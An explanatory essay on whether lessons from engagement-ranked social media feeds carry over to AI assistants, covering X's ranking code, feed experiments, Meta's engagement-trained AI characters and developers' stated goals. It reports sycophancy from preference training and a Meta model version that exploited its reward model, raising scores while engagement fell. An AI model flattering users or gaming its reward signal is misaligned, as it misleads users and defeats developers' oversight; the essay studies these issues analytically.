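# Where the Comparison between Social Media Ranking and AI Assistants Breaks Down

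## What is being compared, and what is the comparison for?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X show each user a feed, a list of other people's posts that software has chosen and ordered for them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini hold a conversation with the user and write the answers themselves. Both have drawn similar complaints, including about political bias and harm to young people. Researchers have studied feeds for about two decades and assistants for only a few years, so people who want to know what will go wrong with assistants and what to do about it often start with what happened with feeds.

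*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) lists five attributes through which social media harmed society and which AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving) and monopolisation. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, makes a similar case in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), calling for outside audits and privacy law before the harms of chatbots grow to the scale of those of social media. Both essays use the comparison to argue for regulation in general. Social media research also offers a narrower engineering lesson, that changing what the ranking system maximises does more good than removing bad posts. Whether that lesson applies to assistants depends on how the two systems work.

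### How a feed chooses posts

Feed ranking means choosing and ordering existing posts for a user by a computed score. X is the best current example because it published code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 and updated it in May. The trade outlet PPC Land reported the January release in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X (2026) describes the steps in the README, the explanatory file that comes with the code.

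The system first gathers a candidate pool, the existing posts from which it will draw the feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across the whole platform. For that search, one part of the software turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another part does the same for every post, and the posts that best match the user go into the pool. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords the user has muted.

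Next comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the record of what this user has liked, replied to and shared. For each post left in the pool it estimates the probability of fifteen different actions. Eleven of them signal interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, following the author or simply dwelling on the post. The other four are marking the post as "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software combines the estimates into one number:

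score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

The ranking weights are multipliers that X gives to each action, positive for actions like reposting and negative for actions like blocking. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the software sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and runs a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

The README gives no values for the ranking weights, but hypothetical values can illustrate how much the ranking depends on them. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply counts 10 and a report counts −100, and the platform then cuts the value of a reply to 2.

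| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score, reply at 10 | Score, reply at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Post B, the one that starts arguments, leads under the old setting and trails under the new one, even though nobody has deleted anything or retrained the prediction model.

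Platforms change these settings often. When Twitter, now X, released a version of its code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the code did not include the formula, which Twitter kept separately because it needed frequent adjustment. Narayanan also welcomed the apparent absence of dwelling from the 2023 formula, since people dwell on trashy content they would never choose to share, but X's 2026 list of predicted actions includes dwelling.

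Most of the fifteen actions are forms of engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies, time spent, further messages and return visits. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the word more narrowly, for scores based only on what a user does from moment to moment, and explains why platforms settled on it. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or even a healthier public life, but these goals don't help its software choose which post to show each person, because there is no good way to trace the long-term effect of such a small decision. Engagement gives the company feedback on every post within seconds.

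Platforms know that engagement is still a stand-in. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), they value it as a way to keep users coming back, and would choose this retention over engagement if they had to. *Ranking by engagement* also holds that the posts with the highest predicted engagement are very often poor ones, such as clickbait, scams and misleading headlines, because engagement measures immediate appeal. Platforms therefore add other signals of quality to the score, though engagement prediction remains the core of a modern feed.

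### How an assistant produces a reply

An assistant runs on a language model, a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each attempt. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently, but it has not yet learned to answer a question the way a user would want.

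Preference training addresses that. The developer collects judgments about replies, typically by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a reply would be rated, and then adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher predicted ratings. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers add a written list of principles, as in Constitutional AI, which makes the process less dependent on ratings. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, observe that both kinds of training rely mostly on judgments of single replies, and seldom on how months of conversation affect a person.

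All this happens at training time, while the developer is still setting the model's parameters. At serving time, when the finished product answers users, the parameters normally stay fixed and the developer steers the model with text, mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. A developer can write an engagement objective into this prompt in plain English. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), an experiment with AI tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, includes a prompt that told the model to be "highly engaging and informative" and to encourage users to like and comment. The researchers' software added any earlier messages after this text, followed by the user's new one.

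The model then computes a probability for every possible next word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a word other than the most probable one. These steps repeat until the reply is complete. Usually, the software has no set of finished replies to sort, and the reward model is used only during training.

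The fault that people most often trace to preference training is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The suspected cause is that people tend to rate agreeable replies higher, so the reward model learns to favour them and training passes that preference on to the assistant. In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry points out that an assistant that always takes your side will not tell you, as a friend sometimes will, that you did something wrong and ought to apologise. Sycophancy is also hard for users to notice because, as a columnist notes in The Indian Express' *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend*, a warm and reassuring answer can look like what they asked for.

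### Two kinds of remedy for feeds

Anyone who wants to improve a feed can act on the posts or on the score. Content moderation acts on the posts, by finding individual ones that break a rule and usually removing them. A milder form is downranking, which leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. The effect of downranking can be out of proportion to the size of the cut. In a simulation by Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a 10% cut in the chance that users would see a post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold because the post no longer spread from group to group.

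A platform acts on the score by redesigning its ranking objective. It can drop an action from the formula, change the action's weight or add a new signal, such as users' answers to a survey. For example, around 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by the likelihood of a click, which had filled the site with lurid thumbnails, and began ranking them by expected watch time.

Many researchers came to favour redesign over moderation, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* explains why. Moderation reaches only the small amount of content that clearly breaks a rule, and most divisive material does not. Attempts to widen the rules lead to biased enforcement, public disputes and reversals. Moderation also comes late, often after a crisis has begun. Most importantly, removing a divisive post does not remove the incentive to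 write another. A feed that gives such posts more distribution teaches people to write them, and some people have reported feeling pushed to be antagonistic in order to be seen, even though they would rather not be. The essay proposes that platforms stop optimising for comments, shares and time spent where a conflict is sensitive, but grants that moderation may still be necessary when violence is at its height.

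Ravi Iyer, of the Neely Center at the University of Southern California, said more bluntly that "content moderation is a dead end". In a Tech Policy Press interview about that phrase, *A Design Code for Big Tech*, he added that he thought moderation had some value. His complaint is partly political. In *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, he calls arguments over what people may say online unwinnable and prefers to regulate product design the way governments regulate food and cars.

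Employee incentives inside the companies also make redesign harder. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, notes that many platforms tie their employees' performance measures to engagement. An engineer who proposes a better ranking score may therefore be rated lower if it reduces engagement.

### The argument behind the comparison

A company wants to offer something that users value, but it cannot measure that value when the software has to act. It therefore builds the system to maximise something it can measure, which is mostly predicted engagement for a feed and the predicted rating of a reply for an assistant. The measure and the value agree much of the time, which is why the company chose the measure. But as the system gets better at raising the measure, more of its output comes from cases where the two differ. Feeds drift towards clickbait and assistants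 towards sycophancy. People who make this argument conclude that, because both systems have the same fault, companies should fix both the same way, by changing the target instead of correcting bad outputs one by one.

That combines a claim about failure with a claim about repair, and someone could accept the first but reject the second.

The claim about failure requires only a stand-in for the real goal, strong optimisation of that stand-in, and a gap between the two. It applies whether the output is a list of other people's posts or a new paragraph. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, build their case on this gap. They argue that in four areas of well-being (thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency), ratings capture immediate benefits but miss harms that develop slowly. One study they cite followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found that early productivity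 gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. A rating given on the day would have recorded only the gains. However, Denton and colleagues are synthesising other people's research, and they state plainly that training is not the only cause of such harms. Their paper makes the gap credible but does not measure how much of the harm comes from preference training.

Clicks and ratings are both stand-ins for what users value, but ratings are arguably closer, because they record what somebody judged to be good rather than what somebody did.

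For the claim about repair to hold, somebody must also be able to access the target, change it without too much expense or effort, and find out whether the change helped. Feeds meet these conditions fairly well. Staff can edit the ranking weights, which are numbers, and a platform can run an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two product versions on live users. Outsiders can also check some of the results. As Belli points out, they can at least gather data on what a feed surfaces from public profiles. If an assistant's target is harder to access, or the results of changing it are harder to see, the same fault may need a different repair.

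Social media platforms have also made less progress than the slogan about changing the objective suggests, and optimising for human well-being remains an open problem in recommender systems. Denton and colleagues report that platforms that moved beyond clicks to what they called long-term value mostly measured it by retention and sustained use, which often failed to address problems such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. An AI company would repeat the platforms' mistake if it changed its objective from ratings of single replies to the number of returning users.

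### Differences of degree or of kind

The most systematic comparison of the two technologies comes from Ruth Appel, then a communication researcher at Stanford. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, checks both against 21 features, several of them adapted from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on face-to-face conversation. On twelve they agree. Both record what users do, learn their preferences, cover any subject, rely on AI, hide their workings and moderate content, for instance. They differ on the other nine:

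| Feature | Generative AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| The medium is itself the conversation partner | Yes | No |
| It connects users with one another | No | Yes |
| Use takes the form of a dialogue by default | Yes | No |
| It usually presents a single output | Yes | No |
| It serves content without end | No | Yes |
| It serves many purposes | Yes | No |
| Most moderation is invisible to the user | Yes | No |
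| Moderation comes before the user receives the content | Yes | No |
| Users can send and receive at the same time | No | Yes |

Appel concludes that for regulation these are mostly differences of degree, not kind. Some have shrunk since she wrote. She described social media as relying on older kinds of machine learning, but X now ranks posts with a transformer adapted from Grok, its sister company's chatbot model. She noted that AI companies made their money mainly from subscriptions, but Belli reports that OpenAI shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users. She wrote that an assistant stops when it has answered, but Belli finds that chatbots often prolong the conversation by suggesting the next task.

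Her conclusion suits the policies she has in mind, which include researcher access, oversight boards, audits and larger safety teams. A government can require an audit whether a company selects text or generates it. Her conclusion is less suited to the lesson about ranking. Counting features cannot show whether a particular remedy will transfer, because the remedy may depend on just one feature, and the table has no row for where a system's objective is located or how quickly anyone can change it.

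Four differences matter most for that lesson. An assistant writes new text for each request, whereas a ranking score can only promote or demote existing content. An assistant has no candidate pool, so moderators have no stock of posts to search, label or take down. Developers fix much of an assistant's objective in its parameters during training, while a platform can change a ranking weight by editing a number. The exchange with an assistant is also private to one user and one company, so other users, journalists and researchers cannot see it unless one of the two shares it.

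## What did changing the ranking achieve on social media?

The advice to change the ranking instead of removing posts comes largely from people who have worked on feeds or studied them for years. It has been hard to test. Companies have changed their rankings many times and reported good results, but outsiders could rarely check those results. Most of the independent experiments are recent, and they focus on affective polarisation, the dislike of people because they support the other party.

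### What the companies changed

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts likely to start exchanges among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Arguments produce comments, so the formula rewarded them. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and politicians were adapting to it, and one Polish party told the company that it had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%.

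Facebook then spent years revising the ranking weights. The Washington Post, which also worked from leaked documents, reported that an angry emoji counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in spring 2020 and nothing from that September. After the final cut, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

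Facebook's record is the best-known support for the lesson. One change to its formula seems to have made the feed worse, and a later one made it better. But the evidence comes from the company and covers what people saw, not how the posts affected them. The size of a change to a formula is also a poor predictor of its effect. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but Narayanan warned in his Knight First Amendment Institute commentary that the tweets' reach could have grown by more or less than that.

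YouTube made a different kind of change in January 2019, when it said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting miracle cures. By the end of that year, it claimed that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of these kinds from channels they did not subscribe to. Outside researchers Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid collected YouTube's recommendations for over a year and found that conspiracy videos became much rarer in the months after the announcement, then partly returned, ending up about 40% less common than when YouTube made its promise. The direction matches YouTube's claim, though the researchers counted recommendations made to a simulated viewer and YouTube measured time watched by real ones.

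YouTube still ranked videos by predicted watching, but it trained software to recognise a class of videos and downranked them. The policy resembles moderation as much as redesign, though people often cite it as a success for redesign.

### What an engagement feed picks

The lesson assumes that engagement ranking selects posts people would not choose for themselves. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in mixed order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

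The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the items being compared normally vary). They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political content, at least, the ranking that increased engagement did not match what users said they preferred.

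A possible reason is that people reply to posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* presents evidence that Democrats on X reply to posts that clash with their values, and that the ranking learns from those replies and shows them more such posts. According to the paper, no one has yet tested this mechanism causally.

Milli and colleagues also tried an alternative ranking, which picked the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that the user had judged. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and the remaining hostility was aimed at the other side about as often as before. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that agrees with them more. A variant that favored the less hostile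 of equally wanted tweets avoided this problem. Nobody used the feeds from either version, though, and the engagement ranking had already picked about half of the tweets available.

### Switching the ranking off and on

The simplest alternative to ranking by engagement is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave randomly chosen users this feed for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less incivility. Their political attitudes, including affective polarisation, did not detectably change.

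*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three more experiments from the same project that also did not change polarisation. One limited reshared posts, one showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and one removed political advertisements. In the experiment on like-minded sources, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut such posts by about a third for some of the 23,000 Facebook users in the study.

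These results are evidence against the idea that a new ranking can calm a country within three months, but they don't show that ranking has no effect. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations, but not smaller ones. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less misinformation than usual for part of the study.

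Another explanation comes from a field experiment on X. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure what happened when people switched in either direction.

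People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who moved the other way did not change their views. Neither group changed in affective polarisation or party loyalty.

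Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed showed users more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and users keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after the ranking is switched off. The Meta participants had also used a ranked feed before their experiment began, so switching it off may not have revealed the effects it had already had on them.

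This explanation is plausible but not settled. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. They had chosen that setting themselves, since X's default is the ranked feed, and may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If the explanation is right, ranking does influence people, but a company that later removes a harmful ranking should not expect to undo its effects.

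### Moving particular posts up or down

Better results have come from experiments that kept the engagement ranking but moved certain kinds of post up or down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They asked 1,256 Democrats and Republicans to install a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

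The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed left unchanged for the first three. In one group the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In another it added such posts. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that this is about as much as American feelings have shifted in three years. Given the margin of error, however, the true gain from seeing fewer hostile posts could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants who saw fewer of them also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

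It is less clear whether the cleaner feed would reduce use of X. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Accounts of the version published in *Science* in 2025 differ from the preprint. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, and ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. It seems safer to assume a small loss of use.

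The largest and longest test so far of changing social media ranking is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to submit ranking designs and had expert judges assess them. They then tested three of the submitted designs and two of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The 9,386 participants used the altered feeds through a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 US election.

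| Design | What it did to the feed | Users | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | 1,391 | Not significant |
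| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 | −0.044 |

The remaining 2,729 users kept their normal feeds. Taken together, the five designs reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. On the thermometer scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of that change came from people feeling less warmly about their own party, which some would not consider an improvement.

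This was one of ten outcomes Stray and colleagues registered in advance, and the result was only just statistically significant. I would give it little weight alone, but the estimates for all five designs are in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants, mainly those whose feeds received extra news or stereotype-breaking posts, reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximize use, which matters for the business argument.

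A platform could probably achieve more than the experiment did. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so the people writing the posts had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, since people would adapt their posts to the new ranking. The Polish party's response to Facebook's formula makes that believable, but no experiment has tested it.

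### Tests on simulated users

In 2025 Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a bare social media platform where language models played users who could post, repost and follow one another. Partisan clusters, a dominant elite and louder extreme voices emerged even without an engagement ranking. They then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people who usually disagree both rate well. The improvements were modest, and some remedies eased one problem but worsened another. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that the problems arise from how reposting shapes whom people follow, which fits what Gauthier and colleagues saw on X.

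*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) reported a more hopeful result with a narrower aim, which was to increase engagement with news. Its 13,835 simulated users saw real tweets. Adding two news posts to a feed of forty raised the news share of all their likes, comments, reposts and follows from 1.1% to 7.6%. Placing those two posts at or near the top raised it to 40.8%.

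That last figure probably reflects the behavior of language models more than that of people. A person scrolls through a feed, whereas the model receives all forty posts as one long text, and models tend to give extra attention to certain positions in a long text. Even in the unaltered feeds, 70% of the simulated users' actions fell on the first three posts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution about the size of the effect. The added-news condition was the only one they could compare with an experiment on people, a YouTube study that found a similar effect per unit of extra news.

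Simulated engagement is also a poor guide to whether people benefit. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, real users who received extra news did not become better informed. A simulation can help researchers choose which design to try first, but simulated users have no lasting opinions or well-being to measure.

### Does redesign beat moderation?

None of these experiments compared a new ranking with better moderation. Each tested its changes on feeds that the platforms were already moderating, and ranking and moderation are hard to separate in practice. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes removing clearly illegal posts and ranking the rest as steps in a single process. A ranking that performs well once the worst posts are removed might perform badly if they were left in.

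The successful experiments also make the two remedies harder to tell apart. Piccardi and colleagues used software to identify objectionable posts and rank them lower, much as YouTube did with borderline videos. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern Global News that "we didn't remove anything", because removal might raise concerns about censorship. This made a real difference to users, who could still find every post, but somebody still had to decide which posts were objectionable, a dispute that redesign is supposed to avoid. The chronological feed, which needs no such decision and drops engagement ranking, did not reduce polarisation in either the Meta or the X experiment.

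The experiments support the complaint that moderation reaches too little content. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that made up a tenth of the feed, and a platform could hardly delete that much lawful political speech. Stray and colleagues add that most users rarely see misleading content, which was one of their reasons for promoting good posts instead of only suppressing bad ones. The argument about incentives may be even stronger, but it rests on events at Facebook, not a controlled test.

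The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than "redesign beats moderation". Ranking strongly affects what people see, and changing it can make American partisans feel one or two degrees warmer towards each other on a hundred-degree scale, while they use the platform almost as much. There is much less evidence that changing the ranking improves mental health. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being from switching X's ranking on or off, and none of the five designs in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was built mainly to improve it.

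## Are assistants optimised for engagement as feeds are?

Changing a feed's ranking can help because the ranking mostly maximises engagement. If assistants are also optimised for engagement, the same advice could apply to them. The best evidence that some assistants are optimised this way comes from Meta, whose researchers published two papers in 2026 on how the company uses engagement to train its AI characters and to choose between versions of an assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for something else, but have published much less about how they decide which version of a model to release.

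### How Meta trained its AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions of a language model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users create, share and chat with the characters, mainly for entertainment and company. The team built the model from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model. They developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025. Their stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters during a test week, and depth is how much they use them, averaged over everyone who uses them at all.

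A developer cannot train a model directly on these measures, because training requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect a score, and nobody can calculate how a parameter affects whether someone comes back another day. The team therefore trained other models to predict what would engage people, and used those predictions as the score.

The most important of these was a reward model. Trained annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then chose the more engaging of two possible replies. The gap between the scores that the reward model gives two replies predicts which one an annotator would choose:

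chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. This method is standard in preference training, but Meta's annotators judged how engaging a reply was, while annotators for a general assistant might judge how helpful or accurate it was.

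The team also trained smaller models on real users' behaviour, which brings the method closer to a feed's. They tried five signals and kept two: whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, and whether the user would give the reply a thumbs up.

All these predictions helped to select training material. The software took conversations from the apps, generated several next replies for each, scored them and kept the best one if its score was high enough. The team trained the next version to imitate the selected replies. It then used reinforcement learning with the annotator-based reward model, leaving out the predictions of user behaviour because a model could exploit them too easily. For example, people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or saying good night, so a model trained to earn thumbs up could learn to flatter.

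Each finished version then went through a seven-day A/B test against the version in use, with each usually receiving a tenth of the traffic. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta has not disclosed what activity it counts, but if depth meant the number of messages a user sends, a 19.4% gain would take someone from 50 messages a week to about 60. In a separate test, training on fresh data from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training on conversations with earlier versions.

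Some of the improvement probably came from a better product. The characters broke their instructions in 26.6% of test replies in version 2 and 5.8% by version 8, and needless refusals in real conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, but this could reflect either warmth or flattery. The main measures that Nie and colleagues report don't cover whether people felt better or lonelier after months of talking to the characters.

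### When a higher score meant less use

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model rated its replies to real users' messages above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, while successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the characters towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. One symptom was a surge in emojis. Another was that the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on conversations collected inside the company. The team has since treated any approval rate above 65% as a warning, and versions 13 to 15 increased engagement again.

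Feeds drift towards clickbait in much the same way, but here Meta was using predicted engagement as a proxy for actual engagement. It noticed the problem because people used the characters less. If a version had raised engagement by making lonely users more dependent, it would have passed the same test.

### Choosing versions by who comes back

The second Meta paper, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), concerns an unnamed general assistant that can use software tools and hold long conversations. Each A/B test takes a week and uses a share of the traffic, so Meta's teams can test only a few of the versions they produce. The researchers wanted to predict which versions would increase engagement before testing them.

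They trained a classifier to estimate, from a conversation and the assistant's reply, the chance that the user would start a new session within six hours. To assess a new version of the assistant, they had it answer the same 4,832 examples as the current one and compared the classifier's average estimates for the two. They then used a formula to forecast the change in engagement over a week from the difference between those averages and three other facts about the versions, including whether one was a more capable model.

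The researchers checked their forecasts against 489 comparisons from 27 A/B tests. The most informative are 113 comparisons from eight tests that began after the team had finalised the formula. The formula produced 75 firm forecasts, of which 58 were right. In the other 17 cases the A/B tests found no clear change, and engagement never moved in the opposite direction. The classifier did far worse without the rest of the formula. It produced 72 firm forecasts, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction. All 31 came from comparisons between a more capable and a less capable model. Return within six hours is evidently a poor guide to even one week of engagement when the models differ that much.

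Meta uses the forecasts to decide which checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) to A/B test and which system prompts to promote. Most of these choices are between equally capable models, where the formula did only slightly better than the classifier alone, possibly by chance. The forecasts are still useful to Meta.

Nobody trains the assistant to raise the classifier's estimates, but selecting among system prompts can have a similar effect. Suppose a team writes fifty prompts, tests the five with the highest predicted engagement and keeps the one that increases engagement most. That prompt has been selected for engagement twice, even though it doesn't mention engagement and a reader would find nothing in it to object to.

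Li, Nath and colleagues acknowledge the danger, writing that "the optimization target is not user welfare". Their classifier cannot distinguish people who come back because the assistant helped from those who come back because it didn't. They therefore want randomised experiments and human review, not forecasts, to decide what Meta releases, but the main outcome those experiments measure is also engagement.

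Both Meta systems resemble X's feed in predicting what users will do, but they use the prediction at a different point.

| | X's feed | Meta's AI characters | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software predicts | Fifteen actions, such as liking, replying and blocking | Which reply annotators find more engaging, another message within ten minutes, a thumbs up | A new session within six hours |
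| What the prediction helps to select | Posts for one person's feed | Replies used to train the next version | Checkpoints and system prompts |
| When it has its effect | Every time the user loads the feed | While Meta trains a version | Before an A/B test |

Meta's methods change the model or the prompt for everyone who uses that version, according to what engages people on average. A feed can learn that one user often engages with arguments about football and show that user more of them the next day. Neither paper describes a system that chooses each live reply by its predicted engagement.

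### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they want

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

In the same statement, OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are mostly what social media companies wanted from engagement, so a company can stop optimising for time spent and clicks and still be optimising for engagement. A monthly measure is safer than Meta's six-hour one because it doesn't rise further when someone can't leave the app alone for an evening, but it still counts users who come back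 every month because they have become dependent on the assistant.

OpenAI made a more specific commitment in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which use is beneficial. The company also describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and says it covers the model but not the whole product, which includes features such as memory.

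*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. It also says Claude should not encourage people to rely on it unless they would approve of that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but someone who relies on Claude for emotional support probably needs other people too.

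This addresses the right problem because it distinguishes between users' reasons for coming back, which a count of return visits cannot do. It is also used in training, so it is more than a public promise. But Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the document, and that commercial success is central to the company's mission. The document describes how Claude should behave but doesn't cover which figures employees look at when they choose between two versions.

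Google's guidelines for its Gemini app set the goal that Gemini be as helpful as possible without causing harm. They mainly cover content that Gemini should avoid, so they contain little information about engagement.

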